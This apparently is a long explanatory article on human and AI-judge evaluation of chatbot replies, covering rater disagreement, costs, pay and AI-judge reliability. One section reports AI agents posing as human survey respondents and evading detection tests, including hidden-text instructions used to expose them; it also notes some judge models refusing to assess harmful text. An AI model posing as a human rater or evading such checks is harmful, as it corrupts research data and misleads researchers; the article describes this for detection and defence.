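The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where scores typically differed from the average by 0.60 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, where the typical difference was 0.46. The gap is modest, but it is worrying that they disagreed more where a bad reply could do more harm.

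Averaging more experts would make the scores look better without resolving any of this. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* such raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With a single-rater reliability of *r* = 0.269, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.52, and the average of nine would have 0.77, which counts as excellent. But a stable average of three incompatible standards may not match any psychiatrist's judgement.

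Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have helped, because the psychiatrists understood the task and differed on principle. That is convincing for the choice between safety and warmth, but less so for clarity about limits, where one more sentence in the instructions ("give 4 or 5 only if the reply states that it comes from an AI") would probably have removed most of the disagreement. The psychiatrists could still have disputed the rule, but their scores would have measured the same thing.

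Clinicians in another study agreed much more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), they classified chatbots' handling of suicide risk as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful, with a reliability of about 0.77. The two studies used different scales and conversations, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, low agreement isn't inevitable in mental health. A study of three psychiatrists trained in the United States can show that qualified experts sometimes disagree badly, but not how often. Each psychiatrist rated every reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their individual ratings were.

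### When more than one rating is right

Sometimes the disagreement is within a single rater. A rater asked whether "It's probably just stress" is a dismissive reply may think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most evaluations still make the rater pick one answer, which hides the doubt and can distort comparisons between raters.

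The distortion matters most when a developer wants an AI judge to rate as people do. Suppose 100 people rate the stress reply, and two AI judges rate it 100 times each. The table shows which answers the people and each judge accept as reasonable, and how often they choose "yes" when they can pick only one.

| Rater | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Forced to choose, picks "yes" | Accepts "yes" as reasonable |
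|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Judge A | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Judge B | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Judge A matches the human raters' views exactly. It looks wrong on the forced choice only because raters who are torn mostly pick "no", while Judge A mostly picks "yes". Judge B looks perfect on the forced choice but never accepts both answers as reasonable. If the developer wants to block any reply that at least half of raters could reasonably call dismissive, this reply would be blocked under the human ratings and Judge A's, but not under Judge B's.

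Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone are not enough to work out which answers raters consider reasonable, unless the instructions tell raters how to handle doubtful cases. The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. Alternatively, raters can tick every answer they would accept. A developer that already has forced choices can collect both these and tick-all-that-apply ratings on a small sample. In the experiments, 100 items were enough to recover most of the lost information.

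Those experiments covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing an AI judge by forced-choice agreement could yield one that performed up to 31 percent worse than the judge their method selected. However, the human datasets contained only forced choices, so the team had to simulate how often people would have accepted another answer. When this was rare, comparing the full spread of forced choices worked nearly as well as their method. Their method's advantage grew once around 20 to 30 percent of the people who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. How often real raters would accept both answers is still an open question, and the rate surely differs between "Is this sentence grammatical?" and "Is this reply dismissive?"

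### What to do with the disagreement

The maker of the health assistant has several ways to turn 100 ratings of the family advice into a result.

| Method | Result for "talk to your family" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | It passes | The smaller group's objection disappears |
| Full distribution | 69 percent approve, 31 percent object | More raters per reply, and no decision about release |
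| Results by group | 90 percent of one group approve, 20 percent of the other | Enough raters in every group, and a choice of groups |
| Deliberation | Whatever the raters agree on after discussion | Time, and pressure to conform |
| Expert authority | A clinician's verdict | Dependence on which clinician it is |

A majority vote is easy to explain and removes scattered mistakes. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, treat it as a reasonable target when the goal is only to see whether a model matches what most people think. For subjective questions they prefer the full distribution of ratings, because a majority vote gives the same label to a comment that 51 percent of people call toxic and one that 95 percent do.

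Aroyo and colleagues go further, arguing that groups of raters should be examined separately. They use age and ethnicity as rough stand-ins for experiences that are hard to measure, and acknowledge that these categories are simplified. Two people of the same age and ethnicity may still disagree widely. Jafari and colleagues suggest that expert raters declare their approach before they start, so that a developer can compare how a psychiatrist who puts safety first and one who puts engagement first judge the same reply.

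Deliberation works best when someone has missed a fact. If one rater points out that the man with the headache is also taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, the others probably will, and should, change their ratings. Steingrüber and Baum, who argue for combining expert judgement with public participation, also give discussion a role in choosing rules. But Jafari and colleagues warn that experts who talk until they agree may be measuring the group's conformity. A good compromise is to record everyone's rating both before and after the discussion.

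Relying on experts makes sense when they know things that others don't, but it excludes people with other relevant experience, such as patients, carers and peer support workers. A psychiatrist can judge whether the advice "talk to your family" fits clinical guidelines, but may not know what happens in a particular community when a daughter follows it.

None of these methods is neutral. Jafari and colleagues describe averaging as a policy choice because it determines which errors a system makes and who bears the risk. They recommend treating strong disagreement as a warning that the system should act more cautiously or a person should review the case. Human review takes time, however, and caution can also cause harm. For example, a chatbot that ends every difficult conversation with a hotline number may leave some users with nobody to talk to.

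For matters of taste, the maker may not need a common answer, because one user can have brisk replies and another chatty ones. That doesn't work for the referral threshold, because all patients share the same waiting list.

### The case for a single standard

Many questions do have a correct answer. If 40 percent of raters think that 8 grams of paracetamol a day is safe for an adult, they are dangerously mistaken, and the health assistant should not represent their view as a legitimate perspective. Its maker should check the dose against medical guidance and have a pharmacist settle any doubt.

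PRISM's participants differed widely on values, but the importance of factual answers was one of the few things they strongly agreed on. They therefore seem not to want an assistant that softens facts to suit each group.

A single standard has advantages even when no fact can settle which rater is right. Raters can learn it, evaluators can catch people who misapply it, and outsiders can criticise it because it is written down. It may also be safer in a crisis, since a reply to a suicidal user that follows any one of the three psychiatrists' approaches could be better than one that is half directive and half exploratory.

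Applying a factual standard to a value judgement is risky. For example, pharmacists have no special authority over whether an assistant should tell a user a drug dose if she insists. An evaluator can ask experts whether the dose is correct and ask a wider panel whether the assistant should give it.

### More replies or more raters?

Showing where raters disagree requires several raters per reply, so the same budget covers fewer replies. With 1,000 ratings, the maker could have one person judge each of 1,000 replies, ten people judge each of 100, or 50 people judge each of 20.

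If the maker only wants the average approval rate, more replies are better. With *N* replies and *K* raters per reply, and a different person giving each rating, the variance of the average is

σ²(replies)/*N* + σ²(raters)/(*N* × *K*),

where σ²(replies) measures how much approval varies from reply to reply and σ²(raters) how much people differ over the same one. The budget fixes *N* × *K*, so only the first term can shrink, and it shrinks as *N* grows. If average approval is 69 percent and the replies' approval rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 replies and 9 points with 20.

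A single rating of a reply can't show whether raters disagree about it. Fifty raters can measure approval of the family advice to within 13 points, but five can measure it only to within about 40.

Studies differ on whether a fixed budget is better spent on rating more items or on collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of AI systems than rating half as many documents twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison between models more reproducible on the same budget. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that, on at least one measure, 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough for a reproducible comparison on every dataset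 tested. The design needing the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item, compared with the usual three to five.

Those budgets were too optimistic, because the simulations treated every rating as independent. In practice one person rates many items, and 20 ratings from the same strict rater contain less information than 20 from different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling real raters along with their habits. They compared two simulated models, one that matched human ratings and one with 30 percent of those ratings randomly changed, and looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could distinguish them.

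| Data | What the test compares | Ratings needed | Raters per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES conversations | Most popular label | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
| DICES conversations | Spread of labels | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Toxic social media comments | Most popular label | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Toxic social media comments | Spread of labels | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

For the most popular label on the social media comments, ignoring who had rated what in the simulation gave a budget of only 500 ratings, a fifth of the realistic figure. Korn and Welty's advice to use more items for majority labels holds for these comments but not for DICES, where 40 raters per conversation worked best. Evaluators therefore can't rely on one ratio of raters to items for every task.

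The design with ten conversations also has a weakness that the simulation couldn't reveal, because Pandita and colleagues spread the errors at random over all the items. A real health assistant might fail only when a user is pregnant or writes in broken English, and ten conversations would probably include neither case, however many people rated them.

The maker can divide its budget by type of question. For example, it could have pharmacists check the doses in 700 replies once each, and use the other 300 ratings for ten replies about family, faith or the end of life, with 30 people judging each. If it recruits 15 of the 30 from each community, a difference as large as the one over the family advice will be obvious.

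## What does human evaluation cost?

The fee for a human evaluation is the number of items times the number of raters per item times the price of one rating. The price of a rating can vary more than a hundredfold, depending on how long the task takes and who does it.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) assumes that a human judgement costs $5 and an AI judgement a cent or less. At that price, 10,000 human judgements cost $50,000. The paper uses the $5 as an illustration and gives no source for it. Jain and colleagues recruited crowdworkers for 800 paid hours to check sentences by Gemini, and got 25.2 ratings per hour. At that speed, $5 per rating comes to $126 an hour, which is roughly what a lawyer costs. The figure is therefore much too high for quick ratings by crowdworkers, though it is much too low for an expert who needs an hour per answer.

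### What raters earn

Crowdworkers are usually the cheapest raters. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, paid £9 an hour. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $1.25 for a survey meant to take five minutes, or $15 an hour. The median participant not suspected of using AI took 372 seconds, which lowers the real rate to about $12 an hour.

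Trained annotators learn a set of instructions and then work through many items. For *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), four students each received €912.60 for about 50 hours of labelling documents, or €18.30 an hour. A document took them 4 minutes in one task and 10 in another. Annotators for *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems search text and images, earned a base rate of $7 an hour. A question took 10 minutes to annotate and another 4 for someone else to validate.

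Professionals' rates depend heavily on where they work. *LexPilot* (2026) paid two Chinese legal experts with master's degrees $15 an hour. *KoBLEX* (2025) paid Korean legal experts about $75 for 80 items, or $30 an hour if the work took the 2.5 hours the team expected. Yang and colleagues valued American lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those who came through a data company and $1,000 for those from large law firms, who worked pro bono. The study's 242 hours were worth about $48,500, or $16 per judgement.

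Long answers take far more time to grade. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts graded six AI models' answers to 413 questions drawn from real European cases. The answers averaged about 7,500 words, and an expert needed around 5 hours to grade all six answers to one question. Two experts graded each answer, so the work took more than 4,000 hours, or nearly 90 per expert.

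### The budget for 500 answers

Suppose the maker of the health assistant wants three ratings for each of 500 answers, or 1,500 in total. The table combines the speeds and rates above. The crowdworker's speed comes from Jain and colleagues, and the $15 rate comes from Xu and Malkin. The last row applies the lawyers' $125 rate to the speed of the experts in Arnal and colleagues' study.

| Rater and task | Minutes per rating | Pay per hour | Price per rating | 1,500 ratings |
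|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker checking a sentence | 2.4 | $15 | $0.60 | $900 |
| Korean legal expert revising or evaluating an answer | 1.9 | $30 | $0.94 | $1,400 |
| American lawyer choosing between two documents | 1.9 | $125 | $4.00 | $6,000 |
| American lawyer scoring a document with a rubric | 4.7 | $125 | $9.85 | $14,800 |
| Business expert grading a very long answer | 50 | $125 | $104 | $156,000 |

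To estimate the cost for medical advice, the maker would use local doctors' rates. If a doctor charged $200 an hour (an invented figure) and took five minutes to rate each answer, the 1,500 ratings would cost $25,000.

Real budgets are higher than these. The lawyers' times are medians, but the total cost depends on the mean, which a few slow judgements can raise a lot. Yang and colleagues' lawyers took a mean of 4.8 minutes per judgement across both tasks, so a budget based on the medians would have covered only about two thirds of the work.

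Researchers also pay for ratings they don't use. Jain and colleagues collected about 20,000 ratings but kept only the first 28 from each person, about 10,500 in total, to control for differences in speed. At $15 an hour, discarding the rest would have raised the cost of each rating they used from $0.60 to $1.14.

Paying raters more doesn't guarantee better ratings. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 percent of their ratings right, but overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

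AI judges cost much less than human evaluators, though they can cost more than a cent per answer. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI systems that write research reports, the AI judge cost $0.27 per report, or $629 for 2,304 reports. At that price, judging 500 answers would cost about $137. These figures exclude the cost of checking the AI judge. To check it on 12 of the reports, ten annotators with PhD-level training labeled 3,695 combinations of report and criterion. Two annotators labeled each combination independently, and a third settled disagreements.

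### Checking and delay

Someone also has to check the human work. In *LexPilot*, 16 undergraduates earned a total of $560 for writing 800 requests for legal advice. The two legal experts then spent 15 hours each reviewing the requests, which cost another $450.

A large evaluation can take months because raters get tired. *MRMR* recommended at most ten questions a day per annotator, and the work took three months. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) paid 38 experts a total of $48,700 to prepare its test questions and spread each expert's work over 30 to 60 days to prevent mistakes from fatigue.

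Hiring more people can shorten the work if enough qualified people are available. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), which presents a set of Korean professional exams for AI models, used 23 annotators with university degrees, who finished in eight working days for about $14,000. Psychiatrists with experience of chatbots are much harder to find, so a project that needs them can't be sped up as easily.

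AI companies release new models before many evaluations are finished. Xu and Malkin collected their data in July and August 2025, and by the time they finished the analysis, every major provider had released new models. Jain and colleagues' study appeared in 2025, but their raters checked sentences from late 2023 and early 2024 versions of Gemini. Researchers can still learn about raters from such results, but the results come too late to help anyone choose a current model.

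### Panels that can't be reassembled

Arnal and colleagues warn that having the same panel grade each new model becomes steadily less feasible as their organisation loses access to the experts' time. Without those experts, they say, the whole study would have to start again.

A new panel would score even the same answers differently. Arnal and colleagues compared two experts' rankings of the six models' answers to a question and measured a Kendall's tau of 0.34, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. At 0.34, two experts put a given pair of answers in the same order about two thirds of the time.

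Experts also differ in how generously they score. Most gave average scores between 3.5 and 4.0 on a five-point scale, while the second- and third-place models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were only 0.13 points apart. A slightly more generous panel could therefore move a new model up a place.

The new panel can reduce this problem by grading some of the old answers too. If it scores them 0.2 points higher than the old panel did, evaluators can subtract 0.2 from the new model's score. If two experts each spend 50 minutes on every answer, regrading 60 old answers would take 100 hours, and grading the new model's 413 answers would take about 690. Grading the new model on only 150 questions would take 250 hours, and Arnal and colleagues' resampling suggests that 150 are enough to rank the original six models. A new preference ranking would take longer, because the experts would have to read the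 older models' answers again for every question.

A maker who expects to test many versions could instead pay a small panel of experts a retainer. The same people would then be available for each test, though their standards might change as they see more answers.

### What the work costs raters

When human ratings are cheap, the raters are often poorly paid. For *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) paid participants $1 for a survey that took people 8.2 minutes on average, or about $7.30 an hour.

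When raters earn a fixed fee per item, their hourly pay falls if the work takes longer than expected. For *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), a study of ways to make AI outputs more varied, the researchers first did the rating themselves for six hours. They then set a fee of $0.50 per example so that student raters would earn at least the minimum wage. Such a trial is better than a guess, but researchers already know the task, so newcomers may take longer and earn less per hour than planned.

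Experts on a retainer have more security. Arnal and colleagues work for Sovrano AI, a company that gave its experts a fixed monthly stipend and let them choose their hours and leave at any time. But it based the stipend on pay for early-career professionals in each country, which may be low for people whose experience the study depends on.

Crowdworkers can also lose pay and future work if a researcher decides that they used AI. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed AI-written answers. Of those, 17 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and 7 had withheld payment.

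The researchers' evidence of AI use was often weak. The most common signs were an "AI-like" writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44 researchers. But some people naturally write polished prose, and in Xu and Malkin's study the suspected AI users were, if anything, slower than the others.

A few mistaken rejections can disqualify a worker from later studies. Xu and Malkin, like many researchers, admitted only people with an approval rate above 98 percent. A worker with 100 approved tasks falls to 97.1 percent after three rejections. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, even those they suspected, which costs a little more but spares honest workers this risk.

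Safety evaluations can harm raters in ways that the fee doesn't reflect, because raters have to read the threats, abuse and suicidal messages that a chatbot must handle. A daily limit like the one in *MRMR*, which was meant to keep the workload manageable, would also limit exposure to disturbing material. The maker could also let raters skip an item without losing pay. Both measures make an evaluation slower and more expensive.

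### AI answers in human data

If raters let a chatbot answer for them, a developer who pays for human judgement gets an AI's instead. This is especially misleading when the developer is measuring how often an AI judge agrees with people. Suppose the judge agrees with real human ratings 70 percent of the time, but 40 percent of the "human" ratings come from the AI judge's own model and always match its ratings. The measured agreement would be 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100, or 82 percent.

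This can happen even when people don't copy an AI's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), some of the 410 annotators saw a model's suggested labels before choosing their own. They worked no faster, but their labels moved towards the model's. Models scored much higher against these labels than against labels from unassisted people.

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between participants who use a chatbot for part of a study and those who send an AI agent to complete all of it. It also describes a subtler problem, in which people may behave differently because they expect AI to be involved, even when it isn't.

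Estimates of how common AI answers are depend on the platform and on what researchers count. Xu and Malkin, Zhang and colleagues, and *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (5,200 respondents) each compared Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) with other platforms, such as Prolific, which caters to academic researchers.

| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
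|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who repeatedly copied and pasted text or admitted using AI | 8% | 83.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed any of five tests for AI agents | 6% | 41% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | Responses that a detection tool attributed to automated agents | 1% or less on every platform except MTurk | 11–16% |

Some of the people who fail a test are innocent. Zhang and colleagues gave their survey to 211 people in person, and 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five tests. If *f* is the share of respondents who fail, α is the share of real people who fail, and the tests catch every agent, the true share of agents is

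(*f* − α) / (1 − α).

This gives 3.7 percent for Prolific and 39.5 percent for MTurk. Even these figures may be too high, because people at home, unlike those in a supervised room, can look up or paste answers.

Prolific funded the study with the lowest estimates and employs two of its authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to its detection tool. However, Zhang and colleagues used their own tests and also found few likely agents on Prolific. All three studies found that MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, is much worse.

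Reported use of AI in text-heavy crowd work approaches one third, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. Nine of the 155 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' questions about AI-written answers also admitted using AI for part of their own. These figures are mostly for surveys, and rates for rating tasks could differ.

### Can researchers detect AI answers?

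Ordinary attention checks, such as "select 'disagree' for this question", catch careless people but may miss AI agents, as *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) warns. In 2025 Westwood built an agent that evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*.

Better tests look for things that AI does differently from people. Zhang and colleagues' most effective test recorded how respondents typed, since agents often type unusually fast or evenly, or paste whole answers. Other tests used instructions in transparent text, which an agent may follow but a person can't see, or questions that few people can answer but an AI model can. Together, the five best tests caught every agent that worked on its own without knowledge of the tests. They were less reliable when a person helped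 the agent, and one commercial agent with human help got through a third of the time.

Combining tests matters because agents fail different ones. Rilla and colleagues had nine AI agents each complete a survey 40 times. A hidden instruction exposed five of the agents in every run but none of the other four. A record of pasting exposed two of those four, and Google's reCAPTCHA, which estimates whether a visitor is a bot, exposed the remaining two. Together, the three tests would have caught all 360 runs. But a single paste is poor grounds for rejecting someone, since 30.7 percent of the people in Xu and Malkin's study copied or pasted something at least once.

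Someone who knows the tests can design an agent to pass them. An expert with full access to Zhang and colleagues' survey built an agent that its tests never detected, but it cost $6.23 per survey and each survey paid $1, so using it would have lost money. The less carefully designed agents in Rilla and colleagues' study cost far less, from only the electricity to $1.81 per survey, while human participants received £0.75. Detection is therefore the main protection against cheap agents, and researchers have to keep changing their tests.

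Software that looks for AI-written text can help with long answers. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors readily catch simple uses of AI but do little better than guessing when an agent imitates a person with a consistent background and opinions.

Detecting AI use is harder in rating tasks because a score of 4 out of 5 contains no writing style to analyse (*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, 2025) and a click produces no typing record. The maker of the health assistant could ask raters to explain every tenth score in a sentence, which would also help the maker understand the ratings. The maker could also hide an instruction on the page that tells AI agents to choose a particular score.

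Preventing participants from using AI has its own problems. Xu and Malkin suspected 4 of 50 Prolific participants of using AI, and none of another 50 whom they had asked not to, but the groups were too small to show that the request worked. When they disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, suspected AI use fell, but 29.4 percent of responses were of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Rilla and colleagues consider live video sessions with spoken answers the strongest form of verification, but these sessions require many more staff hours.

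Platforms can also take on some of the cost. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company checks participants' identity documents and monitors studies for non-human behaviour. It refunds twice the price of any response found to come from an AI agent. The refund does not cover the delay or any decision the maker has already based on the response.

A platform that charges less per response can cost more per usable response. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* found that companies that recruit their own participants charged more than marketplaces that resell access to other companies' participants, but cost the least per response of acceptable quality. For example, if a rating costs $0.60 and 60 percent of ratings are usable, each usable rating costs $1.00, compared with $0.84 if a rating costs $0.80 and 95 percent are usable.

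## How far can an AI judge replace human raters?

The maker of the health assistant could pay doctors $25,000 for three ratings of each of its 500 answers, or pay about $137 to have an AI judge score them all once. The saving is worthwhile only if the AI judge's scores lead to the same conclusions as the doctors' ratings. Whether they do depends on the question and on whose ratings the judge is supposed to match.

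### How an AI judge works

To score answers for safety with a language model, the maker would take these steps:

1. Write a rubric that explains each score. A 5 might require every dose to be correct and the reply to list the symptoms that need urgent care.
2. Put the rubric, the patient's question and the assistant's reply into a prompt, and ask the model for a short explanation and a score in a fixed format.
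3. Use software to extract the score.
4. If the judge is comparing two replies, run it twice with the replies in opposite orders. Count a win only if it picks the same reply both times, and otherwise record a tie.
5. Have people rate a sample of the same replies, and measure how closely the judge's scores match theirs.

The software can also weight each score by the probability that the model assigns to it, then add the results. If the probabilities are 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5, the final score is (0.1 × 3) + (0.6 × 4) + (0.3 × 5) = 4.2, which is more precise than a plain 4.

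The prompt can greatly affect an AI judge's accuracy. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested GPT-4 as a judge of maths answers. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve some of the problems when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6, and showing it a solution it had worked out beforehand cut them to 3. The maker of the health assistant could put official dose limits in the judge's prompt.

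### From 2023 to 2026

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six chatbots' answers to 80 questions on subjects such as writing, coding and the humanities. GPT-4 agreed with a person 85 percent of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

These figures exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its choice after the answers swapped places. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 63 percent of the time. GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as another person did, but both rates are much lower.

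The AI judge's agreement with human raters also depended on how much the chatbots differed in quality. It was about 70 percent for closely matched pairs and nearly 100 percent when one chatbot was far better. When a developer compares two versions of the same assistant, the two are usually closely matched.

By 2026 there was good evidence that AI judges can handle simple checks. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models on 534 items with yes-or-no labels, such as whether an output encouraged harm, revealed personal information or could damage a brand. The best judge, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. They conclude that AI judges are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security assessments.

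That conclusion depends on one person's labels, so the study can't show whether a second person would have agreed. All the items were in English, and none involved a long conversation. Some models refused to assess harmful text, which makes them poor judges of safety. Asking a model to review its own first verdict didn't help and slightly worsened most results.

AI judges do less well when the task requires interpretation. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models explain what teachers meant in interview excerpts, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the explanations. Its scores broadly followed people's views of which models were better, but often differed from their ratings of individual explanations, especially when the teacher's meaning wasn't literal.

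Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to eliminate weak models, not to replace people. This is reasonable because errors on single excerpts can cancel out in a model's average. But people rated only 12 interpretations from each model, so the evidence about averages is also limited.

### One judge, two panels

An AI judge's agreement with humans can depend heavily on which humans a researcher asks. Narayanan (2026) showed this in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, using the public dataset SummEval. In that dataset, 16 computer systems each summarized the same 100 news articles, and three experts and five crowdworkers scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

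Narayanan had six sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 score the same summaries, and calculated how their scores correlated with each panel's average. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Scores compared with the panel | Correlation with experts | Correlation with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest judge | 0.13 | 0.03 |
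| Largest judge, 64 times the size | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| One member of the panel, compared with the rest | 0.76 | 0.62 |

How good the largest judge seems depends on whose ratings it is compared with. It matched the experts' ratings fairly well but the crowdworkers' too poorly to seem useful, and making the judge larger improved only its match with the experts.

The crowdworkers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of other crowdworkers, which wouldn't have happened if they had been clicking at random. For coherence, the panel's average rating had a reliability of 0.83 for the crowdworkers and 0.79 for the experts, so both panels would have passed the usual check for noisy ratings. The judge's weakness can't explain the gap either, because the experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

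Narayanan then measured how much of the variation in scores depended on which system had written the summary. This was 18 to 34 percent for the experts, depending on which quality they were rating, but about 1 percent for the crowdworkers, the amount expected by chance. The crowdworkers' scores depended more on the article, which explained 11 to 16 percent of the variation, against about 6 percent expected by chance. They had apparently responded to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared.

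Patients using the health assistant might likewise give consistently lower scores to answers about frightening illnesses, whichever version wrote them. Their ratings would be reliable but wouldn't help the maker choose a version.

The study doesn't show that the experts were right. The panels also followed different procedures. The crowdworkers rated once, alone, while the experts rated twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round. SummEval reported the experts' agreement as 0.41 after the first round and 0.71 after the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The crowdworkers' agreement was 0.49, so the experts agreed less than the crowdworkers until they saw each other's scores. Narayanan can't tell whether expertise, procedure or something else made the panels' ratings differ.

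The evidence also comes from one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template. Narayanan examined 13 datasets that researchers use to validate judges, and only SummEval had the data needed to repeat the comparison summary by summary. One clear case shows that an agreement figure can depend on the panel, but not how often it does.

### Some questions suit a judge better than others

Even with a single panel of experts, agreement varies with the question. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three AI models rate 200 conversations on 21 dimensions. In each conversation, one person described a personal problem and another offered support.

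The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, with a median of 0.60. Among the experts, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

The experts agreed well about things they could point to in the text, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice (0.77) or encouraged the other person to say more (0.69), but poorly on whether a response communicated an understanding of the person's experiences (0.29). The AI judge tended to do well on the questions where the experts agreed and badly where they didn't, while the crowdworkers' results followed a different pattern.

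Low agreement with a judge may therefore mean that the question is vague, in which case hiring another expert wouldn't help much. The maker of the health assistant should rewrite the question before deciding who will answer it.

Kumar and colleagues compared the AI judge's ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, but compared the experts with each other one pair at a time. This favours the judge, because a median is less affected by one expert's mistake and so is easier to agree with. The judge's slightly higher median kappa therefore doesn't show that it was better than an expert.

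People and AI judges can also find different items hard to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 models rate the SummEval summaries. They used a statistical model to predict each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the dimension. They counted an item as hard to judge if its ratings were far from the predictions.

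Cong and colleagues found a rank correlation between the experts and the larger AI judges of 0.69 for the quality of the summaries but only 0.09 for how hard they were to judge. Across the full panels, the AI judges had particular trouble checking whether a summary was consistent with its article. By each group's own standard, 75 percent of these ratings were hard for the AI judges and 51 percent were hard for people. Items on which human raters easily agree are therefore not necessarily safe to leave to an AI judge.

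### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

A model that receives the same prompt will often produce nearly the same output, so having an AI judge score the same answer again provides little new evidence, though the matching scores may reassure a developer.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97 percent of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92 percent. Yet Llama's scores correlated at only 0.28 with the average of nine human raters, and Qwen's at only 0.34. On a 100-point scale, Llama's scores were about 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's were about 10 points too high.

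The human raters' scores correlated at 0.97 with each other, so noise in their ratings can't explain the difference between their scores and the AI judge's. Larger judges would probably match people better, but a developer can't confirm this by running them repeatedly.

Agreement between different judges is somewhat better evidence. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The comparison exposed one judge that reported invented facts where none of the others did. But the judges could all share a mistake. DeShong and colleagues present the comparison as a way to choose candidates for expert review, which they haven't yet carried out.

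#### Order and length

AI judges have some of the same biases as human raters. Zheng and colleagues had three AI judges compare pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65 percent of the pairs, and Claude-v1 did so for 24 percent. When the verdicts differed, it was usually because the judge favoured whichever answer came first. Running each comparison in both orders corrects for this bias but doubles the number of comparisons.

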